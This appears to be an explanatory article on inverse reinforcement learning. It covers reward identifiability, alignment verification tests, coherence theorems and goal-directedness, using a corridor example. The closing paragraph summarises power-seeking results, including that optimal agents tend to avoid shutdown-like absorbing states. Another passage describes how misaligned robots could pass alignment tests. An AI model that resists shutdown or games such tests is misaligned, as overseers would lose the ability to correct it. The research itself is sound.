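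Behaviour also doesn't show how bad a feature is if the agent always avoids it. The blog post *Goal completion* describes a rocket that has to dock with a space station. Moderate acceleration makes passengers uncomfortable and has a penalty of 10, while hard acceleration kills some of them and has a penalty of 1,000. The best trajectory uses neither. An observer who sees only that trajectory can infer that both are worth avoiding, but not that hard acceleration is a hundred times worse.

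If the list of features leaves out something the agent cares about, there may be no sensible weights. In the same post, an observer who doesn't know about the discomfort expects the rocket to accelerate harder and can't explain the slower approach. In the corridor, this happens if the only feature is being in B. Then b = w and a = c = 0, so the inequalities require both w ≤ 0 and w ≥ 0, which leaves only w = 0. The same policy has many explanations when each cell can have its own reward.

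### The behavioural equivalence class

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the set of all weights under which a policy is optimal its behavioural equivalence class. It is the feasible set expressed in features. Their example is a grid with two rows of three cells, in which the top left cell ends the task, the top middle cell is grey and the rest are white. From the top right, the agent avoids the grey cell by going around through the bottom row. With γ = 0.9, the class is

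w_white ≤ 0 and w_grey ≤ 2.539 w_white

White cells can't have a positive weight, or the agent would put off finishing to collect more reward. The number 2.539 comes from comparing the two routes. The detour replaces one grey cell with a white one and adds two more white cells, two and three steps later, so it is worth taking if grey is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times as bad as white. The agent's behaviour therefore shows at least how many times worse grey is than white, as well as which is worse. This minimum ratio depends on the agent's patience, approaching 3 for a very patient agent and 1 for a very impatient one.

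Some parts of the policy are more informative than others. Brown and Niekum show that a demonstration from another starting cell reveals only that grey is no better than white, while one from the top right reveals the whole class. Their algorithm searches for a small set of demonstrations that implies all the constraints. On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, it needed about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learner trained on these chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which tried to shrink the volume of the remaining weights, stopped after about 8 pairs at its most careful setting, and the learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

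Brown and Niekum also state that any weights in the class lead to a policy as good as the original, provided the reward isn't constant. This can fail when two policies tie. Under the corridor rewards (0.9, 0, 1), for example, staying in A is as good as walking to C. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), a learner that breaks the tie by staying earns 0, while walking to C would earn 8.1.

### Testing whether an agent shares a person's values

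In a later paper, *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) address these ties, which matter when a person wants to check a robot's values. They set out to design a short "driver's test" that any robot could take. They call a robot aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function, so they require every policy that is optimal under the robot's reward function to be optimal under the human's too. Checking that the robot's reward function is in the feasible set of the human's policy isn't enough, because that set includes the zero reward, under which any behaviour is optimal. Replacing ≥ with > in the constraints that separate optimal from suboptimal actions guarantees that their requirement is met.

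If the robot is rational and its reward depends on the same features as the human's, the tester can check these strict inequalities in several ways. The robot can report its weights, its rewards or its values, or say which of two trajectories it prefers. For a human with rewards (0, 0, 1) in the corridor, two questions about trajectories are enough:

- Starting in B, is it better to go to C now than to wait a step first? A "yes" means b < c.
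- Starting in A, is it better to leave for C now than to wait a step first? A "yes" means a < 0.1b + 0.9c.

Brown and colleagues found that two such questions were also enough in a larger grid, an island where the reward is +50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary cell and −50 for each water cell. One question checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it prefers crossing land to crossing water. They also generated 50 random grids for each combination of grid size and number of features, and sampled 50 reward functions for the robots to be tested. The tests based on weights or trajectory preferences made no mistakes, but tests that checked only the robot's action in selected states sometimes passed misaligned robots.

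If a robot may act randomly and the tester can only sample its actions, no finite test is certain to catch every misaligned robot, because a bad policy can produce the right action by chance each time. An observer who knows the complete policy doesn't have this problem.

In a driving simulator, the researchers inferred the human's values from answers to preference questions. With simulated humans, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. In a pilot where the researchers answered the questions themselves, accuracy peaked at 72%. That figure is weak evidence either way, because they decided which reward functions counted as aligned by judging whether a trajectory from each looked reasonable.

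A pass in a single environment shows agreement about what to do there, but doesn't establish agreement about what is good. Robots with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) for states A, B and C both answer "yes" to the two corridor questions. If somebody then closes off C, the first robot will settle in A and the second in B.

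## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

A reward function is identifiable from a source of data if no other reward function would produce the same data, however much the observer collects. An optimal policy never identifies a reward function in this sense, because the policy's feasible set always contains many reward functions. Researchers therefore often use a weaker definition, calling a reward function identifiable "up to" some change that doesn't matter to them, such as adding a constant.

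The formula for the feasible set, r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a), leaves the reward ambiguous in two ways, because the values V and the penalties ζ (the slack in the inequalities) can both be chosen freely. If the agent makes mistakes of a known kind, the slack disappears, but V can still be chosen freely.

### Potential shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of change to a reward function never alters which policies are optimal. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

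γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted total of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels against the negative term in the next bracket, and the last uncancelled term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s₀) from the value of every policy starting at s₀, so the optimal policies stay the same. This result does not depend on the transition probabilities, so potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

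In the corridor example, the original reward is 1 for each step in C and 0 elsewhere, Φ(B) is 5, and the other two potentials are 0. The last column shows how much the agent loses by taking an action once and then acting optimally.

| Cell | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Loss (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| A | right | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| B | left | 0 | −5 | 1.71 |
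| B | stay | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | right | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| C | left | 1 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| C | stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal policy under the shaped rewards is still to walk to C and stay there, even though entering B now gives a reward of 4.5 from A and 5.5 from C. Leaving B gives a reward of −5, so an agent that enters from A and leaves a step later gains 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. The largest reward in the table is for going left in C, which the agent never does. A large reward for entering a state is therefore not evidence that the agent prefers that state.

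Shaping can also change what the agent seems to like about a state. With Φ(C) = 10 and the other potentials at zero, the agent gets 9 for arriving in C, −9 for leaving and 0 for staying. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it likes being in C or only likes arriving and dislikes leaving. The order of the state values also changes, since V(C) is now 0 while V(B) is still 9. Shaping does preserve the difference in return between two courses of action from the same starting state.

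Shaping accounts for only part of the ambiguity in inferring rewards from an exactly optimal policy. The rewards (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) for states A, B and C both fit the observed walk, but waiting a step in A lowers the discounted return by 0.36 under the first and by 0.855 under the second. Shaping doesn't change these losses, so it can't turn one reward function into the other.

### Why noise removes the slack

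Many IRL methods assume that the agent chooses noisily, and they describe its choices with one of two behavioural models. One is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards. β sets the agent's precision. The agent chooses almost uniformly at random when β is near zero and almost always picks the best action when β is large.

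A soft-optimal policy, also called a maximal causal entropy policy, maximises expected return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus for each choice is λ times its entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In state s, the policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q also includes future bonuses.

A Boltzmann-rational agent evaluates each action as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, while a soft-optimal agent allows for its own later randomness. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who might miss a connection has a reason to take the direct train, so the soft-optimal model may plausibly describe people with limited abilities.

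The two are hard to tell apart by eye in the corridor. The table uses the reward of 1 in C, with β = 1 and λ = 1.

| Cell | Action | Boltzmann-rational | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 69% | 70% |
| A | stay | 31% | 30% |
| B | right | 63% | 60% |
| B | stay | 26% | 28% |
| B | left | 11% | 12% |
| C | stay | 71% | 69% |
| C | left | 29% | 31% |

The Boltzmann-rational agent goes right in A about 2.25 times as often as it stays. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 0.81, which is exactly the penalty for staying. An observer who knows β can work out all four penalties this way. The agents with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) behave identically when they are exactly optimal, but when they are Boltzmann-rational they go right in A 59% and 70% of the time, respectively.

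Noise is informative here because the agent errs less often when an error loses more reward. If it instead picked a random action a tenth of the time regardless of the reward lost, the observer would learn no more than from an exactly optimal policy. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same policy, so an observer who doesn't know β learns only the ratios of the penalties.

For soft-optimal agents, Cao and colleagues derive the whole set of compatible rewards by rearranging two equations. The policy satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)]. Hence

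r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

For any function V over states, there is exactly one reward function under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and V is its value function. The reward for an action equals its log-probability under the policy, scaled by the temperature, plus V at the current state, minus the discounted expected V at the next state. The policy determines only the first of these terms. In a three-cell corridor with seven rewards to infer, the policy supplies four independent probabilities, which leaves three unknowns, the value of V at each cell.

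The simplest choice, V = 0, gives r = λ log π. The soft-optimal agent in the table then gets −0.36 for going right in A and −1.20 for staying, which only reflects how often it takes each action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching for a reward of this form with a standard IRL method is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the data. An observer who does this can imitate the agent perfectly but still has no explanation for its behaviour. According to Cao and colleagues, the popular maximum entropy approach to IRL implicitly involves a similar choice, since it in effect treats the value function as constant and the agent as myopic.

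### Environments that allow identification

State-only rewards rule out most potential shaping, because shaping must then add the same amount for every action in a state. In A, staying adds 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A) and going right adds 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A), which are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). From B, the agent can reach all three cells in one step, so all three potentials must be equal. If they all equal k, shaping subtracts 0.1k from every reward, so in the corridor it can only add the same constant to every reward.

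A noisy policy reveals preferences that the exactly optimal policy leaves ambiguous. The Boltzmann-rational agent's loss from staying in A is 0.81 = 0.9(V(B) − V(A)), so V(B) − V(A) = 0.9. Its loss from staying in B is 0.9 = 0.9(V(C) − V(B)), so V(C) − V(B) = 1. Substituting these into the Bellman equations gives a = b = c − 1. The agent is therefore indifferent between A and B, and prefers C to either by 1 per step.

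| Agent | State-action rewards in the corridor | State-only rewards in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | seven free numbers, limited by inequalities | three free numbers, limited by two inequalities |
| Noisy, with known noise | three free numbers | one free constant |

State-only rewards don't guarantee this result in every environment. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either one in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. For a soft-optimal agent whose moves always succeed, they prove that state-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

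The corridor fails this test if the agent can no longer stay put. It then has to move from A or C to B, and from B to A or C, so A and C are linked to each other but not to B. The agent spends every second step in B no matter what it does, so raising the reward in B by 0.9 and lowering the rewards in A and C by 1 doesn't change its choices. The observer therefore can't find out how B compares with A and C, but the agent's choices in B still show how much it prefers C to A.

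A deadline can also make rewards identifiable. Kuno Kim, Shivam Garg and two co-authors studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for soft-optimal agents whose moves always succeed. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps with the same reward function throughout, so its policy changes as the end approaches.

Suppose the original corridor agent starts in A and has three steps. On the last step there is no future to consider, so its noisy choices show how the rewards of the actions in each cell differ. On the step before, an agent in B chooses where to spend the last step, and its choice shows how the cells compare. Together, these choices determine all seven state-action rewards up to a constant. The deadline makes this possible, as the state-only assumption did before, because it fixes the value of the future at a known moment.

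Cao and colleagues extended Kim and co-authors' result to environments where moves can have random outcomes. In one version, for moves that always succeed, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough if the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within d moves. The corridor has d = 2, which gives the three steps above. If the agent can't stay, no deadline is enough, because an agent that starts in A is always in B on even-numbered steps.

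According to Cao and colleagues, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar obtained a result like the formula for r in 2002, using a different model of random choice. Magnac and Thesmar also raised a concern about identification, which Cao and colleagues answer by showing that a finite horizon can identify the rewards if the agent has enough distinct actions and its reward function doesn't change over time.

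### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer doesn't always need the exact reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by sorting reward functions into classes, both by the data they would produce and by the result they lead to in a given use, such as computing an optimal policy. Not knowing which reward function produced the data is harmless for that use if all reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result.

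When a reward function can depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action, there is a further ambiguity called S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to two states, the observer can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for the other so that the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward. This ambiguity doesn't arise when rewards depend only on states or state-action pairs.

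| Observed policy | What can change without changing the policy | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | the values, the sizes of the penalties, redistribution | yes | usually not |
| Boltzmann-rational | potential shaping, redistribution | yes | yes |
| Soft-optimal | potential shaping, redistribution | yes | yes |

The last two columns assume that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The first row also assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with some probability, so the observer can treat any action the agent never takes as suboptimal. Skalse and Abate prove that without this assumption, the observer might learn a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one.

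Learned rewards do not need to be exact to produce an optimal policy. An observer who only wants a robot to walk to C can use either (0.5, 0, 1) or (0, 0.5, 1). The choice between them does matter for picking a second-best plan. A robot that starts in A and stays there forever gets a return of 5 under the first reward function, while one that moves to B and stays there gets 0.5. Under the second, the returns are 0 and 4.5.

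An observer can infer the agent's whole ranking of policies from a noisy policy, but this is not a ranking of states. Shaping can move reward from being in C to arriving in C without changing how the policies rank. For state-action rewards, this ambiguity does not affect predicting or imitating the agent in the same environment, but it hinders finding out which states the agent likes. These results also require unlimited data and the correct model of the noise, since an observer with the wrong model may infer the wrong rewards.

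### Changing the environment

The guarantees in the table can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a one-way door is added to the corridor, so that the agent can still go from B to A, but going right in A leaves it in A. With the original reward of 1 in C, an agent in C stays there. With the shaped rewards for Φ(B) = 5, stored as one number per action, going right in A still gives a reward of 4.5, although the agent no longer gets to B. Repeating that action forever has a discounted return of 45, and an agent in C would go to A to do it.

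The problem is that the shaping term was attached to the action. The 4.5 was the discounted potential of B, so the agent should receive it only when it arrives there. If the reward depends on the next state, the formula gives zero for pushing at the closed door, and the optimal policy stays the same. But the observer can't learn this from behaviour in the old corridor, because going right always worked there, and that behaviour is consistent with any reward for trying to go right and ending up in A.

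Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general when rewards may depend on the next state. Redistribution changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action the same. If a data source can't rule it out, the inferred reward may give the wrong optimal policies when the transition probabilities change, however slightly. In their example, an agent on a slippery grid tries to go right and moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. If the floor stops being slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

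A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. With Φ(B) = 100 and γ = 0.9, shaping adds 90 to the reward for entering B from C and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving B, and the two cancel after discounting. If γ falls to 0.8 and the rewards stay the same, the round trip gains 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, far more than the 0.8 that the agent loses by being away from C for a step, so the agent would shuttle between B and C forever.

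Skalse and Abate use a scale from 0 to 1 to measure how differently two reward functions rank policies. They prove that the worst case is always 1, even for tiny changes in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. This holds for every true reward function. But the result concerns only the worst compatible reward function, and an observer who has good reasons to exclude odd reward functions can do better.

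State-only rewards are one such restriction. In the original corridor, a noisy policy identifies them up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the best policy in any environment where the agent never stops. The observer could therefore predict what the agent would do with a one-way door, a slippery floor or a different discount factor. An exactly optimal policy isn't enough for these predictions, even with state-only rewards, although observing the agent in several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. Even with a noisy policy, the predictions depend on the state-only assumption, which fails if, for instance, the agent dislikes stepping left.

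## Policies that reveal no preference over states

Every feasible set contains the zero reward, and with rewards on state-action pairs it also contains many less trivial ones. An observer who looks for a goal behind any policy will therefore find one. Rohin Shah based an objection on this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He was answering the argument that a sufficiently rational advanced AI must maximise some utility function (a numerical rating of outcomes) and will therefore pursue goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* sets out the objection as two premises and a conclusion. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system that maximises a utility function need not be goal-directed.

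The conclusion follows, but whether the first premise is true depends on what the numbers are attached to.

### Rewards on actions, histories and states

A corridor agent might go right in A, go left in B and stay in C. If it starts in A or B, it moves between the two forever, and if it starts in C, it never moves. If it gets a reward of 1 for taking the action this policy chooses in each state and 0 otherwise, the policy is the only optimal one. A reward defined this way makes any deterministic policy the only optimal one in any environment, so Shah's premise is true for rewards on state-action pairs.

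The same is true of ratings of whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that rates the history it produced above every other history.

With state-only rewards, the premise is false. The shuttling agent could have stayed in A, so going right is optimal only if V(B) ≥ V(A). It could also have stayed in B, so going left is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B), and therefore V(A) = V(B). In B the agent goes to A rather than C, which requires V(A) ≥ V(C), and in C it passes up B, which requires V(C) ≥ V(B). All three values are therefore equal. Each reward is the value of a cell minus 0.9 times the value of the next one, so the rewards are equal too, and the policy is optimal only for an agent with no preference among the three cells.

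The table gives the feasible set for each of the twelve policies.

| Action in A, B, C | State-only rewards that fit |
|---|---|
| right, right, stay (observed) | c ≥ b and a ≤ 0.1b + 0.9c |
| stay, left, left | a ≥ b and c ≤ 0.1b + 0.9a |
| right, stay, left | b ≥ a and b ≥ c |
| stay, right, stay | c ≥ a ≥ 0.1b + 0.9c |
| stay, left, stay | a ≥ c ≥ 0.1b + 0.9a |
| stay, stay, left; or right, left, left | a = b ≥ c |
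| right, stay, stay; or right, right, left | b = c ≥ a |
| stay, stay, stay; or right, left, stay; or stay, right, left | a = b = c |

The three policies in the last row all use every cell as a destination. If a policy never sends the agent to some cell, not even by having it stay there, then a reward of −1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else makes the policy optimal, because an agent that starts there leaves at once and never returns. A policy that uses every cell as a destination sends the agent into each one from exactly one place, so the agent moves in closed loops (staying put is a loop of length one). The value can't fall along a loop, because the agent could have stayed where it was, so the value is the same all the way around. Comparing neighbouring cells on different loops shows that it is the same everywhere.

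This argument works in any connected environment where moves always succeed and the agent can stay put or undo any move. Policies that reveal nothing are rare in such environments, making up only 10,946 of the roughly 1.5 billion policies in a corridor of twenty cells. Some of the others still reveal very little. For example, an agent that goes right in A and left in both B and C shows only that it doesn't prefer C, and that if it cares about A and B at all, it likes them equally.

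Shah agrees that the mathematics is more interesting when outcomes are states of the world, but adds that utility functions over states can't capture everything we're interested in, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system will have one. The calculation shows that no preference about *being in cells* explains the shuttling agent's behaviour, but not that the agent has no preferences. It may be indifferent between the cells, or it may enjoy walking back and forth. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah on the separate question of whether advanced AI will tend to become goal-directed.

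### The toy coherence theorem

John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) addresses the same question for agents that care only about where they end up. Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise Wentworth's idea in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*: a policy is coherent in the long term if it fits some value function that satisfies the Bellman equation with no immediate payoff.

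In the theorem's setting, moves always succeed and the agent may take the time into account. According to the theorem, some policies can be optimal only if every final state has the same value, and these are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

The proof works backwards from the final time T. Let V[S, t] be the best final value that the agent can still reach from state S at time t. Then

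V[S, t] = max V[S′, t+1], over all states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

and a policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest V. Now suppose that the agent could move to either X or Y from two different states, and that it chooses X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice requires V[X, t] ≥ V[Y, t] and the second requires V[Y, t] ≥ V[X, t], so the two are equal.

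An optimal agent in the intermediate state X at time t ends in a final state worth V[X, t], and one in the intermediate state Y ends in a final state worth V[Y, t]. Since V[X, t] = V[Y, t], these final states must have the same value, even if they are different states. If P ties with Q and Q ties with R, then P ties with R. When such ties link every final state, all final states must have the same value.

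For the converse, Wentworth groups the final states that must tie. If there is more than one group, the agent's choices may rank some groups above others, but not in a circle, because that inconsistency would merge them. The groups can therefore be put in order. Using each group's position in that order as the value of its states gives non-uniform values for which the policy is optimal.

When the shuttling agent has one step left, it takes a circle of choices to show that C ties with A and B. The agent picks B over A when in A, and A over B when in B, so A and B must tie. No such pair of opposite choices involves C, since B is the only cell from which the agent can reach both A and C in one step. But the agent picks A over C in B, C over B in C, and B over A in A, so all three must have equal value. With two steps left, the circle isn't needed, because the agent can reach every cell from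 any start. It always ends in the cell where it started, so all three cells must be equally good places to end.

In the corridor, the policies that fail this test are the same three that fit only constant state-only rewards, and for the same reason. A policy passes exactly when there is some cell the agent never chooses as its next one, because a low final value there explains the policy. The observed policy passes, and if the agent follows the same rule until the end, the final values must satisfy v(A) ≤ v(B) ≤ v(C). The ranking of A and B, which discounted rewards left open, comes from the last step, when an agent in A goes to B with no time left to continue to C. An observer who sees only the walk from A to C never sees that choice.

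The theorem assumes that the agent receives no reward before the final time. If the observer may also choose rewards for earlier times, they can again reward whatever the agent does, so every policy counts as coherent. Wentworth compares this with electric fields. Some arrangement of charges can produce any given field, so no field can be ruled out on its own, but far fewer fields are possible in a region known to contain no charges. On this view, coherence is a test of whether an agent maximises utility over particular things, and the test can rule out behaviour only at a distance from those things.

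Exact optimality is less important. If the agent may fall short of the best value by ε, an inconsistent choice implies that the two values are within about ε of each other, rather than equal. A shuttling agent that makes small mistakes could therefore have preferences between the cells, but only weak ones. Uncertainty about the current state is a bigger obstacle. Wentworth writes that it destroys the proof, because a value function over earlier states no longer makes sense when the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

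### What the theorem assumes about goals

Readers who commented on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* mostly accepted the proof but debated its usefulness. One objected that the theorem assumes most of what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually derive a utility function from preferences, while this one starts by assuming that outcomes have values. In reply, Wentworth cited an earlier argument that optimising some part of the world, in the ordinary sense, amounts to maximising some utility function over it. By that argument, a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it maximises utility over things far away.

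The same commenter still objected that any system counts as an optimiser if we describe its effects in a contrived enough way. The reply was that the theorem requires only a notion of space and time that gives "far away" a meaning, not a list of resources or interesting properties. That is a weaker assumption than the commenter alleged, but the theorem still requires a list of states, and the result depends on what those states include.

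Steve Byrnes made this precise with environments shaped like trees. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state, each route is the only way to reach its final state, and therefore the best way, so every route passes the test. We can turn the corridor into such a tree by including a record of the route in the state. An agent that starts in A and shuttles for two steps then finishes in the state "in A, having gone A, B, A", and may want to be in that state.

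A reply called this technically correct, but Byrnes considered it mostly irrelevant in practice, because the real world offers different ways to reach what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same endpoint. In Byrnes's example, a person who cares about what a history ledger contains in 2050 can do whatever they like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, Byrnes would call this a way of building an agent that cares about its path, rather than a preference about the distant future.

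Another commenter described a building in which people who enter by the front door choose prize room A and people who enter by the side door choose prize room B. These choices are inconsistent if only the room matters, but they can be optimal if going straight ahead is worth 3 points and the state records whether the person did so. The reply was again that coherence is informative only where the environment has plenty of "empty space" without reward and where different routes merge.

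The preferences an observer infers from a policy therefore depend on how the environment is described. When different routes lead to the same state, the observer has assumed that the agent doesn't care which one it took. The policy can't confirm this assumption, but if it is optimal only when every state has the same value, the observer has good reason to doubt the assumption.

### Counting the rewards that fit

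The theorem sorts policies into those that fit some non-constant goal and those that don't. Xu and Rivera propose a graded measure, which they call goal-directedness. They compare two ways of drawing a policy at random. In uniform policy sampling, every policy is equally likely. In uniform reward sampling, each reward comes independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, and the agent then adopts an optimal policy for those rewards. The score of a policy π is

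G(π) = P(π | reward sampling) / P(π | policy sampling)

A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward is more likely to produce the policy than picking a policy at random.

With state-only rewards, a reader can work out these probabilities for the corridor by hand. C has the highest reward a third of the time. In half of those cases A comes second, and its reward is equally likely to be anywhere between those of B and C. The agent should stay in A if that reward is in the top tenth of the range, so the policy "stay, right, stay" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/60. The other cases where C is best lead to the observed policy, which therefore has a probability of 1/3 − 1/60 = 19/60. Uniform policy sampling gives each policy a probability of 1/12, so the observed policy scores 12 × 19/60 = 3.8.

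| Action in A, B, C | Chance under reward sampling | Score | What the policy shows about the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, stay, left | 0.333 | 4.0 | B is at least as good as A and C |
| right, right, stay (observed) | 0.317 | 3.8 | C is at least as good as A and B |
| stay, left, left | 0.317 | 3.8 | A is at least as good as B and C |
| stay, right, stay | 0.017 | 0.2 | C is at least as good as A, and A as B |
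| stay, left, stay | 0.017 | 0.2 | A is at least as good as C, and C as B |
| the other seven | 0 | 0 | at least two cells tie |

The chance in the second column is the volume of the policy's feasible set, which is the share of all reward functions in that set. When rewards were drawn from a bell curve instead, the figure for the observed policy was almost the same, about 32%. Four of the seven policies with a score of 0 fit some non-constant rewards, but only rewards with exact ties, which a random draw never produces.

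The score is a poor guide to how much a policy reveals. Suppose an agent stays in A, goes right in B and stays in C. This makes sense if its rewards in those cells are 0.95, 0 and 1, because A is nearly as good as C and moving between them would mean spending a step in B. Unlike the observed policy, this one determines the complete order of the three cells, yet it scores 0.2, well below an average policy, because so few reward functions fit it. A low score can thus mean either that the agent has no preference between states or that it has a precise and unusual one. This measure of goal-directedness rises when a policy fits more goals, whereas the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) falls as the goal gets easier to satisfy.

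### The classifier experiment

An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has about a million deterministic policies, so estimating the chance of each one by drawing rewards is impractical. Xu and Rivera get around this with a classifier. Toss a fair coin, draw a policy by reward sampling if it lands heads and by uniform policy sampling if it lands tails, and train the classifier to guess from the policy which side came up. Let p be the probability of heads given the policy. By Bayes' rule,

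p = P(π | reward sampling) / [P(π | reward sampling) + P(π | policy sampling)]

and rearranging gives G(π) = p / (1 − p). For the observed corridor policy, p is 0.317 / (0.317 + 0.083), or about 0.79, which again gives 3.8.

They also wanted to favour simple goals, because a contrived reward function can explain almost anything. In their sparse variant, they pick a random number k between 1 and the number of transitions, then give random rewards to k transitions and no reward to the rest.

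Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. Moves always succeeded, and the agent could stay put in every state. They computed an optimal policy for a sparse random reward in half of the environments, chose a random policy in the other half, and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most predictive feature was whether the policy stays in one state indefinitely. The second was the number of states within one step of those the policy visits, and the third was how long the policy takes to enter a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

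Optimised policies stayed put in fewer states and passed through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera connect both findings with power-seeking, but the corridor suggests a simpler explanation for why optimised policies stay put in fewer states. A random corridor policy stays put in 1.33 cells on average, and an optimal one in 1.03. An optimal agent needs somewhere to settle, but it has a reason to settle in two places only if they are nearly equally good.

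The classifiers could not learn to distinguish policies optimised for sparse rewards from those optimised for rewards everywhere. Since k was equally likely to take any value, about half of the transitions had a reward on average, so the "sparse" rewards were often not very sparse. The measure also had little basis for distinguishing policies in less structured environments. When the transition probabilities were random, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards looked roughly uniformly distributed, and the most common one appeared one to three times. These counts are weaker evidence of uniformity than they seem, because if these environments also had a million policies, the counts would look much the same even if three quarters of those policies never occurred.

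Xu and Rivera also compared the score with Wentworth's idea of coherence. They took policies trained on Taxi, a small game about delivering a passenger, and changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops and no value function without immediate payoffs could fit the policies. Their classifiers rated the changed policies about as goal-directed as the originals. The classifiers seemed to detect how often a policy stays put, and Xu and Rivera count this as evidence against the classifiers.

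They also question Wentworth's definition, because the gap between an action's learned value and the discounted value of the best next action grew during training, when they expected it to shrink to zero. By the Bellman equation, that gap equals the immediate reward once training is complete. Every step in Taxi has a non-zero reward, so the gap should not reach zero. The result shows that Taxi is not one of the environments the definition is meant for.

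### What most reward functions recommend

The volume of a feasible set can also be used to predict what an agent with unknown rewards will do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that it is optimal for a reward function drawn from a given distribution. In the corridor with uniform state-only rewards, going right in A has an optimality probability of 0.317 + 0.333 = 0.65, and staying there has the remaining 0.35.

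Turner and colleagues' main argument doesn't need a uniform distribution. If staying in A is the only optimal choice, A must have a higher reward than B, so swapping their rewards makes leaving the only optimal choice. Each reward function that makes staying the only optimal choice can therefore be paired with one that makes leaving the only optimal choice. It follows that for at least half of all ways of assigning the same rewards to the cells, leaving is at least as good as staying. They prove similar results for larger environments in which one action leads to a copy of everything another action leads to, and possibly more.

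They define the power of a state as the average, over reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If each cell's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, B has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of the three rewards, because the agent can reach the best cell from B in one step and stay there. A and C have a power of about 0.738 because the best cell may be two steps away.

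These results limit what an observer can learn from common behaviour. Leaving A rules out only about a third of the reward functions, while staying would have ruled out about two thirds. Turner and colleagues show that when an agent maximises its average reward over time, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a state that it can never leave, provided that it can reach other places to settle. In their example, Pac-Man, dying leads to a permanent "game over" screen, and most reward functions favour staying alive even though few of them resemble the game's score. An agent that avoids being shut down has therefore not shown that it values its own survival, since it may want something else that it can only get while running.

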